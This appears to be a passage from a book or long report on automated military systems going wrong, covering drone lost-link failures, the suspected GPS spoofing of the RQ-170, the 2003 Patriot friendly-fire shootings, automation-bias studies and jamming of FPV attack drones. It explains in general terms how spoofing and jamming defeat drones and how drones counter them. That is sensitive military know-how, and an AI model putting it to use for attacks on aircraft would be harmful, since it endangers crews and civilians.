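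Software on the aircraft monitors the uplink. If the signal stops, the software usually waits for a timer to expire before starting a lost-link routine, such as returning home, because most interruptions are short and a drone that turned back at every one would get little done. Until then, the drone keeps flying as it was. At 200 knots, it would travel 3.3 nautical miles (6.2 kilometres) during a 60-second timer, so it would cross a border 3 nautical miles ahead before the routine started. A 10-second timer would cut the distance to about 1 kilometre, but a 15-second dropout would then interrupt the mission.

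After losing contact with its crew, the drone follows a stored route. A simple route might have it climb, circle at a safe point while the crew tries to reconnect, and head for base when its fuel falls to a set level. Near the base, a local crew can take over by direct radio, and some aircraft can land themselves. If none of this works, the drone circles until its fuel runs out, or a program brings it down earlier on ground chosen for the purpose.

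If a Predator loses its control link, it follows a route that the pilot has entered as an "emergency mission", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Predator that vanished in September 2017. The aircraft had been flying for about 16 hours when a new crew took over. Within a minute, they lost the video and the ability to send commands. Radar operators and a fighter crew searched near the aircraft's last position and along the emergency route but did not find it. The investigators never learned why the link had failed or where the aircraft went.

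While the link is down, any missiles normally stay on their racks because the crew cannot fire them, but they become a danger if the aircraft crashes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009) describes a Predator that lost contact in April 2009 and crashed with a Hellfire missile on board. That September, another Predator carrying a Hellfire crashed after a mechanical failure, and friendly troops destroyed what was left of it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2010). *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, by Chivers, Gall and colleagues, describes leaked military records that include accounts of risky missions to reach crashed drones before the Taliban could take their weapons.

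### A Reaper heading for Tajikistan

Early on 13 September 2009, the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan lost what the Air Force calls positive control. Harwood, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, explains this as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it control inputs. The Reaper kept flying towards the edge of Afghan airspace. A crewed American aircraft then "took proactive measures", in the words of U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), to bring it down in a remote area. The Reaper hit a mountainside without hurting any civilians.

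More details came out ten months later. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which relayed a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents, the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan. Its crew tried repeatedly to reconnect. As a last resort, commanders sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield, and its crew knocked out the Reaper's engine with a Sidewinder missile. The Reaper's operator regained the link at the last minute and deliberately steered the drone into a mountain.

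After the link failed, the fallback program must have either failed too or followed a bad route, because nobody would have wanted an armed American drone to fly into Tajikistan. It is unclear which happened. An Air Force spokesman declined to speculate, and the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* said only that a board would investigate.

A pilot in another aircraft provided the last safeguard. This worked because a fighter was close enough and its crew could find the Reaper. The crew searching for the Predator in 2017 could not find it, and a force that sent out hundreds of drones at once could not keep a fighter ready for each.

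### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that weighs up to 3,150 pounds (1,430 kilograms), at its airfields around Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal reported that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff. The helicopter should have returned to base, but it flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington, DC.

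A Fire Scout helicopter drone flew about 23 miles (37 kilometres) out of control before its crew regained control roughly 40 miles from Washington. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quoted a Navy commander as saying of the return program, "That did not happen as planned". Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) put the time without control at 20 minutes. IEEE Spectrum, citing the New York Times, put it at about 30 and reported that fighters were nearly sent to intercept the helicopter. The distance and times imply an average speed of 46 to 69 miles an hour, so the helicopter would have needed another 35 to 50 minutes to reach Washington if it had flown straight there.

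The Fire Scout's control link failed, and the program meant to handle a lost link failed too. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly", but The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that the software error combined with a user's action. The operators regained control by switching to a second ground control station. The helicopter could therefore still receive commands, and at least part of the problem may have been on the ground.

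A return routine is hard to trust until testers have cut the link in flight, at different points of the mission and with the operators making plausible mistakes. The Navy found this fault near a second control station and within reach of American air defences, and it restricted Fire Scout flights afterwards. Over a war zone, the Navy might have lost the aircraft to the same fault without anyone learning why.

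### When the routine runs and the aircraft still crashes

Two Reaper accidents show a different problem. In both, the lost-link routine started as its designers intended, but on a runway.

In September 2020 a Reaper lost its uplink while still rolling after landing at Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. Another unit was trying to launch a Reaper on the same frequency, against the current frequency plan. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*, the landing aircraft received both signals at once and could not receive data from its own ground station. Its lost-link routine called for full power and a takeoff, but the aircraft was already turning left out of control and ran off the paved surface. The loss was about $42 million.

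The second accident, at Kanoya Air Base in Japan in August 2023, took 33 seconds from touchdown to crash. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on it gives the sequence:

| Seconds after touchdown | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Reaper landed normally, and the pilot pulled the throttle lever back to idle |
| 3 | The uplink failed, and the routine set full power to go around |
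| 12 | The aircraft lifted off |
| 18 | The uplink returned, and the engine dropped to the idle setting of the pilot's lever |
| 22 | The aircraft stalled |
| 29 | The pilot pushed the lever fully forward and pitched the nose up steeply, which made the stall worse |
| 33 | The aircraft hit the runway |

The routine had got the Reaper safely off the ground, but the aircraft was no longer safe once the link returned and took it off autopilot. The crew should have moved the throttle to match the routine's setting, or switched off the ground antenna to keep the aircraft on autopilot. The investigators blamed the loss of the uplink and the crew's failure to follow that procedure.

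The crew did miss a standard step, but the design also returned control to the pilot without checking whether his lever was in a sensible position, and he had six seconds between liftoff and the handover to notice. A safer design might keep the routine flying the aircraft until the pilot confirms that he is ready. However, that extra step would delay a crew that had just regained its link and needed control immediately, for example because the routine was flying towards a border or a weapon was about to hit the wrong target.

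### How did Iran get the RQ-170?

The RQ-170 Sentinel is an unarmed American stealth reconnaissance drone. On 4 December 2011 Iran announced that it had shot one down. Four days later Iranian television showed an almost intact aircraft, as AIN's *Iran Claims Shootdown of Stealthy U.S. Drone* (2011) reported. The NATO-led force in Kabul said that operators had lost control of an unarmed drone over western Afghanistan. US officials told ABC News that the drone had been on a CIA mission, according to *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran* (Martinez, 2011).

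An Iranian engineer then gave the Christian Science Monitor another explanation, which the paper reported in its follow-up, *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* He said Iran had overpowered the satellite-navigation signal guiding the drone with a signal of its own. The drone had then landed "on its own where we wanted it to", he said, without the Iranians having to break into its command link. If so, they gave the aircraft a false position and its own software landed it.

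The condition of the airframe makes a shootdown very unlikely. It also casts doubt on the American account of a malfunction, because an aircraft that fell from the sky should have been in pieces. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* reports that US officials could not explain how Iran had got it whole. A senior official told Fox News that the takeover claim was "ludicrous", but that official had as much reason to deny an Iranian success as Iran had to claim one.

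Explanations of the RQ-170's loss to Iran depend heavily on what the drone was programmed to do without its link, and outsiders disagree about that. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) objected that the lost-link procedure had the drone orbit until the link came back, because wind and traffic made an unsupervised landing too risky even at its home base. If so, deceiving the drone about its position would have moved the orbit but not caused a landing. Carr's *Open Source Analysis of the RQ-170 Stealth Sentinel Loss to Iran* (2011) took a report on the drone as evidence that it could land without an operator, in which case Carr thought Iran might simply have been lucky.

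A malfunction requires the fewest assumptions, though it depends on a lucky landing. False navigation signals are possible, but the public evidence for them is mainly the engineer's word, and Iran had already changed its story once. The least likely explanation is that Iranians flew the drone through its command link as the crew would have. They would have had to forge commands that the aircraft accepted, and the engineer said they did not need to.

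In every account except the shootdown, the link to the drone failed. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether the fallback program also failed or worked properly and landed the drone in the wrong country.

### What encryption and authentication protect

Encryption keeps an eavesdropper from watching the video or reading the orders. Authentication lets the aircraft check that a command came from someone with the right key, and a good scheme also rejects a recording of an earlier command. Together they make it much harder to take over a drone through its link, but they do not prevent jamming. In Kuwait, a friendly crew accidentally broke another crew's link by transmitting on its frequency.

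They also do little against an intruder who has reached the ground control station, because the commands sent from there are genuine. In October 2011 malware infected ground stations at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews fly Predators and Reapers. Carr complained that the Air Force's public account left out what the malware was, how it had spread and how technicians had removed it. Navigation signals need separate protection because they reach the aircraft by another route. An autonomous weapon's target description also needs separate protection, because an intruder who altered it before launch could redirect the attack without interfering with the link in flight.

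In October 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that such weaknesses were common in weapons generally. Pentagon testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Programme officials often believed their weapons were secure, and they dismissed some results as unrealistic. They were partly right, because a real enemy may find it harder to reach the network where a test begins. But the testers mostly used simple methods, and a hostile state could use better ones.

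In 2021 the same auditors found that some weapons contracts still lacked clear cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer has little reason to build in protection that the contract doesn't require, and adding it to a finished aircraft is expensive. Testing was still behind in 2025; for example, the F-35's cyber tests were unfinished. The military keeps most detailed results secret, so the public cannot tell how many of the faults it had fixed by 2026.

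### An F-35B without its pilot

On 17 September 2023 a Marine Corps pilot was approaching Charleston, South Carolina, through cloud and heavy rain in an F-35B, the version of the fighter that can land vertically. He had switched it to its slow landing mode when an electrical fault knocked out both main radios, the landing aids and the transponder, which identifies the aircraft to air traffic control. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Command Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the F-35 Mishap of MAG-31* (2024), his main displays probably failed at least three times.

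The pilot broke off the landing and commanded the jet to return to normal flight. When his helmet display went dark again, he believed the aircraft was not responding. He ejected at 1,746 feet, 41 seconds after the electrical fault. Five seconds later, the jet completed the return to normal flight that he had commanded.

The F-35B flew on for 11 minutes and 21 seconds after its pilot ejected, climbed to 9,329 feet and crashed into woods about 64 nautical miles from the airfield. Charleston's controllers lost it on radar less than six minutes after the ejection because its transponder was not working, it was designed to be hard to see on radar, and it eventually flew too low. Searchers did not find the wreck until the following afternoon. The jet's flight-control software kept it stable as it drifted, but investigators found that it was not holding any set course or altitude, although Marine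 Corps Times' *Marine pilot loses command after ejecting from F-35B that kept flying* (2024) described it as flying on autopilot.

The investigator concluded that the pilot had erred by ejecting from a flyable aircraft in very difficult conditions. The pilot had 2,822 flying hours, but only 32 of them in the F-35B. The flight manual contributed to the mistake. It defined loss of control as any failure of the aircraft to respond properly to the pilot's inputs, and called for ejection if that happened below 6,000 feet. The investigator thought this definition too broad and recommended limiting it to the controls for pitch, roll and yaw. He recommended no punishment, but the head of the Marine Corps later removed the pilot from command of a squadron.

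An F-35 depends on the pilot in its cockpit, so no fallback program took over, and nobody on the ground could steer the jet away from houses. Nobody on the ground was hurt, and the jet carried no weapons. The Marines spent a day looking for it, and if it had carried bombs, they would have had to look for those as well.

Engineers could write a routine that turns an empty fighter out to sea. The routine would need a reliable sign that the pilot had left, such as the firing of the ejection seat, and working navigation, some of which the electrical fault had just disabled. A false signal would be worse than having no routine, because the software would take control from a pilot who was still in the aircraft.

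### Returning, continuing or crashing

No single instruction would have been right for all these aircraft.

| Default | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | During a brief dropout over open sea | Near a border or a city |
| Circle and wait | Over friendly territory, with plenty of fuel | Within range of enemy missiles or the jammer that cut the link |
| Return to base | When the route and the navigation data are sound | When the base is under attack or the navigation signal is false |
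| Land at once | On a clear runway held by friendly forces | In enemy territory, where it hands over the aircraft |
| Crash on purpose | Over empty land or deep water | Over people, or where an enemy can collect the weapons |

The RQ-170 shows why the owner of a secret aircraft might prefer a crash to a gentle landing. US officials considered bombing the downed drone or sending a special operations team to destroy or retrieve it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*. A self-destruct mechanism would have spared them that choice. But a false alarm could destroy a working drone, and an enemy who learned to trigger the mechanism could bring down a whole fleet by jamming the aircraft.

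Crews can reduce the problem by updating the stored route during the flight. Suppose a pilot enters a straight course home at the start of a patrol. After two hours at 200 knots, the drone may be 400 nautical miles away, and the straight line home may cross another country. The crew has to notice this and enter a new route while the link still works. If crews change every two hours on a 16-hour flight, the third crew may assume that the second already updated the route.

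A drone's default response to losing its link also determines how much an enemy gains by jamming. If every drone flies home when it loses its link, a jammer can stop an attack without shooting anything down, so some attack drones finish the attack without an operator. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons contains a rule for lost communications.

Returning home is probably the best choice for most reconnaissance drones in peacetime, because it gives the crew a chance to reconnect and keeps the aircraft away from foreign territory. In a war, however, the drone approaches its own side's air defences without a crew who can answer a radio call, and the people at the missile battery may have only a few seconds to identify it.

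## The Patriot shootings of 2003: an automatic defence that fired on friendly aircraft

Air defenders can also misidentify crewed friendly aircraft. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet with a crew of two. In April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. The two shootings killed three airmen. Both times, the software had wrongly reported an enemy missile.

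### How a Patriot battery classifies and fires

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the software follows it as a track. The software classifies the track by its flight profile (roughly its height, speed and path) and by other signs, including whether the object answers an electronic challenge. A ballistic missile, for example, falls steeply from a great height. An anti-radiation missile flies straight at the battery because it homes in on the radar's emissions.

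The electronic challenge is called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. IFF modes include Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed or the battery may lack the right codes.

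In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how the crew controls firing. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the person is on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

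Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, giving the crew few chances to influence what the software does. An engineer at the manufacturer told him that the control logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft do not fly that high, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted great risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the software has many more chances to mistake one object for another.

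When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley recalls reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot hit one, and after the war the Army trusted automatic mode more than he thought was justified.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the pilot had just begun his descent. His flight path matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew's display showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They challenged the track and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their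 rules of engagement allowed, and hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found several other safeguards that might have saved the aircraft.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
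|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have |
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
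| Aircraft routes | Planners had not allowed for where the Patriots were and which way they could fire |
| The crew's judgement | Training had concentrated on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms |

At least two of these failures may have had the same cause. Without its own communications equipment, the battery could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore knew less about the friendly aircraft around them, and the inquiry thought the lack of equipment might also explain the missing Mode 1 codes. Two safeguards offer little more protection than one if the same failure disables both, as with duplicate delivery routes for nuclear codes.

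The Tornado's crew could not have known they were in danger. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. The procedure for flying with a failed transponder only helped crews who knew about the failure. Investigators found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any challenge during the mission.

### The F/A-18 and the F-16

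After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. This added a human decision, but making a launcher ready also removed the last barrier to automatic fire.

In April 2003 a Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley says the false track was later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. To prepare for a shot, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". But the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed an F/A-18. Hawley thinks the director either did not know about the setting or forgot it under pressure.

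American doctrine separates permission to commit a weapon from permission to fire it, but the combination of settings had merged the two, so an order to get ready had the effect of an order to shoot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and had not done so. Hawley considered that unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

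In the third incident, a Patriot battery was the target. It mistakenly tracked an American F-16, which attacked its radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Americans in the air had taken the battery for an enemy missile system. This time a pilot made the final decision to fire, so human control did not prevent the mistake.

### Why a rare error produced so many wrong shots

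The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight intercepts clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, though 41,000 sorties and nine missiles give about 4,600 to 1.

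Patriots shot down an aircraft on only 2 of those sorties, or 1 in 20,500. But Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American batteries made only 11 engagements in the whole war, so 18% of their engagements destroyed friendly aircraft. The two rates differ so much because many friendly aircraft were flying and there were few real missiles to engage.

Let F be the number of friendly sorties, M the number of enemy missiles and e the chance that the software mistakes a friendly sortie for a missile. The expected number of false alarms is eF. If the software detects every real missile, the share of alarms that are false is eF / (eF + M). The table applies these formulas to 41,000 sorties, first with the 9 missiles of 2003 and then with a hypothetical 900.

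| Chance of error per friendly sortie | False alarms | Share false with 9 missiles | Share false with 900 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.09 | 1% | 0.01% |

Software that is right about 99.9% of friendly sorties would still give more than four false alarms for every real one in a war like that of 2003. With 900 missiles, 96% of the same software's alarms would be real. Patriot's automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but the Defense Science Board concluded that they were a poor match for Iraq. To judge how far to trust an alarm, a commander needs an estimate of how many missiles to expect as well as a test of how often the software misclassifies aircraft.

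For anti-radiation missiles, the record was worse than 18%. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, and the only supposed anti-radiation missile that American Patriots engaged was the Tornado. This supports the British inquiry's view that the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Whether to fire on a doubtful alarm also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If 41 alarms are false for every 9 that are real, firing makes sense only if letting a missile through is more than 4.6 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A ballistic missile with a chemical warhead, which the coalition feared, could easily meet that test if it was heading for a crowded camp, but an anti-radiation missile aimed at a single radar might not.

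The risk on individual sorties differed widely from the averages. A jet was in little danger if its transponder worked, but in great danger if its transponder was dead and it was descending towards a battery. Around 60 batteries may also have observed the same aircraft many times, so the Board estimated millions of chances for an error. If there were two million, one fatal error per million observations would account for both losses. Engineers would struggle to make the software much more reliable than that, so it may be easier to keep friendly aircraft out of situations where the software makes mistakes.

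### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air defence chief, wrote that the job of Patriot crews was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and asked for help with what he saw as their lack of vigilance.

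Hawley and his colleagues traced the problem to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers had not fully fixed this and the crews' training did not cover it. The crews practised fixed drills more than judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

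Automation bias only partly explains the two shootings. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the software's wrong classification, but they had little to check it against. Their best reason to doubt it would have been knowing that the software made such mistakes. The Army's testers had discovered these mistakes, but the crew had not been taught about them. The F/A-18 was shot down mainly because of confusion about a setting.

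Experiments can separate these influences better than an accident inquiry. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden.

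In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the predicted chance of a change rose from 20% for people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25% for people with some, then fell to 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers less often than people who had got them all wrong.

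Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much. Their results are consistent with this, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since about half the advice was right. The differences are also fairly small, and the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake.

In a second study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all these trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for factors such as practice scores, the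 rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may overstate their distrust of AI. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and got AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes roughly 519 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

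The cadets' lower error rate suggests that training can help, but the study can't show that training caused the difference, because the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did. The problem is also harder for a Patriot crew. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently very accurate. If a system wrongly shoots at 1 friendly sortie in 20,500, its operators might never see it make a mistake before a fatal one.

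Distrusting the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Training operators to doubt every output would therefore replace one kind of error with another, so they need to know when the software tends to be wrong.

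### The argument from speed

Defenders of automatic fire reply that missile defence leaves no time for people to deliberate. Hawley, despite his doubts about automation, agrees that engaging ballistic missiles is too complex and fast for a person to take part in every step. Suppose a battery detects eight missiles 60 seconds before they land, and each interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach its target. An operator who had to approve every shot would have 40 seconds for eight decisions, or 5 seconds each. The operator might well approve every shot without checking, or let some missiles through. Pentagon policy therefore makes exceptions for some supervised defensive weapons.

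This is a strong argument when the target really is a ballistic missile. Commanders could allow automatic fire against ballistic missiles and require human approval against aircraft, but the software classifies the targets. The battery that destroyed the F/A-18 was set to fire automatically only in its ballistic-missile role. Requiring human approval to fire on aircraft does not protect an aircraft if the software has labelled it, or something near it, as a missile.

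The argument is also weaker when an attack is smaller or slower. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, and using more of it would probably have prevented the shooting. Iraq's nine missiles came over 30 days, so the batteries had nothing to shoot at nearly all the time and could have stayed in semi-automatic mode until a warning came. However, a surprise attack might then have got through, and switching modes often would have created more chances for the kind of confusion that led to the F/A-18 being shot down.

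People can do much of the necessary thinking hours or days before anyone fires, by tightening the criteria, loading the codes and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Most of the failures in the Tornado case were in this kind of preparation, and fixing them would not have slowed the defence against a real missile.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work in "low-clutter" places such as high altitude or structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground. He is a former Army Ranger who once authorised his men to fire on the wrong position, and his argument about ground combat is persuasive. But the skies over Iraq and Kuwait, though free of rubble and crowds, were full of friendly aircraft, which a missile battery has to distinguish from the few objects it should destroy.

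### AI targeting that outpaces human checking

On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a hearing in Washington told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. They argued that people have less time to intervene as AI identifies and recommends more targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The concern also applies to weapons that are not autonomous, because a person may formally approve every strike and still check very little.

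These warnings do not establish that a particular strike went wrong because someone trusted the software too much. There is better evidence that targeting has become faster. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. Using it, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US commanders reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran.

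Faster targeting does not necessarily mean more errors, since the software may also catch mistakes that tired analysts would miss. To test the witnesses' claim, investigators would need records of how long reviewers spent on each recommendation, how often they rejected one, and how many approved targets were wrong. A rejection rate near zero could mean either that the recommendations were excellent or that nobody was really checking them.

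The argument from speed is much weaker for attacks on buildings than for missile defence. Defenders must decide before a missile lands, but a warehouse will usually still be there in an hour. If one officer had to review 100 recommended buildings in an hour, there would be 36 seconds for each, less than the Patriot crew had for the Tornado. But the officer's own commanders would have set that deadline, and they could change it by adding reviewers or attacking fewer buildings. For targets that move, such as missile launchers, the argument is stronger than for buildings but weaker than for missile defence.

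### What changed after 2003

The British recommendations dealt mainly with the transponder that had failed unnoticed. Every aircraft was to exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off. Engineers were to modify the Tornado so that every type of IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence also wanted closer coordination between air route planners and those who ran operations. It said in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

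The US Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that air defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors, and giving operators more control over the battery through new software, displays and training.

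The Army developed a software version called Post-Deployment Build 6 to correct many of the problems the war had exposed. Hawley and his colleagues worked on the training and helped evaluate the new version. Testing of the next version, Build 7, ran from May 2012 to January 2013, according to DOT&E. Hawley was still worried in 2017. He thought the Army had not fully grasped how different Patriot's crowded airspace was from the airspace Safeguard's automatic logic was written for.

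Testers would find it hard to prove that such software is safe enough. To be 95% confident that it wrongly attacks fewer than 1 friendly sortie in 20,500, they would need about 61,500 test sorties with no wrong attacks. Nobody can fly that many for a test, so testers have to rely mostly on simulators. A simulator can produce thousands of friendly aircraft, but it will include a silent transponder or a false track from interference only if somebody thought to add it.

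Operators also need practice with false alarms if they are to have more control. The Board wanted training to include confusing scenarios and surprises that crews had not been briefed on. Instructors then have to decide how many of the alarms should be false. Crews will learn to fire at every alarm if none are false in training, but too many false alarms may make them hesitate when a real missile is a minute away.

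## Drones that complete an attack after jamming cuts the link

A Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight, but the pilot of a small attack drone often loses contact with it a few hundred metres from the target. Both armies in the war in Ukraine rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera until the drone hits something and explodes. A jammer near the target can drown out the pilot's commands and make the drone crash.

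Engineers have responded with terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a weapon to its target in the last part of the flight. The drone can then finish the attack without its pilot, who can't call it off once the link has failed. Some developers are also building drones that find their own targets.

### Why jamming works best near the target

A drone's receiver picks up the pilot's signal and the jammer's noise together, so its ability to read commands depends on how strong the signal is relative to the noise. In open air, a radio transmission weakens with the square of the distance. If both transmitters are equally powerful, the jammer's noise is (P/J)² times as strong as the pilot's signal, where P is the drone's distance from the pilot and J is its distance from the jammer. Halfway between them, the two are equally strong. When the drone is 10 kilometres from the pilot and 250 metres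 from the jammer, the noise is 1,600 times as strong as the signal.

Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by CSIS, a Washington think tank that interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Larger Russian jammers cover wider areas, and Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too.

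The link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone controlled through Starlink, sometimes loses its connection when a steep dive points its antenna away from the satellite, as a Ukrainian drone specialist explained in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*.

### Ways to keep the pilot connected

A relay drone can repeat the pilot's commands from closer to the target. In the example above, a relay 2 kilometres from the attacking drone would cut the jammer's advantage from 1,600 to 64. That may be enough to keep the link if the relay also has a stronger transmitter or a directional antenna. However, the relay needs its own crew, and the enemy can shoot it down.

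Radios that hop between frequencies are harder to jam. Such a radio helped the V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone, pass a Ukrainian test against seven powerful jammers. But a V-BAT costs about a million dollars, while an FPV drone costs a few hundred.

Since 2024, both armies have also flown FPV drones that unwind a thin glass fibre behind them. Commands and video travel through the fibre as light, so jamming cannot affect them, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. But the spool takes up much of a small drone's payload and limits its range, often to 10 or 20 kilometres, and the fibre can snag on a tree or break.

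Software can also fly a drone through a jammed area without attacking anything. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jamming and the pilot takes over again. This helps when the jamming covers a belt along the front, but not when the jammer is beside the target.

Jamming is therefore a reason to use onboard guidance, but drones can also avoid jamming by using fibre-optic cables. Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is a separate reason, and fibre doesn't address it because each fibre-controlled drone still needs a pilot. If software made more of the decisions, one person could operate many drones at once.

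### Following, finding again and searching

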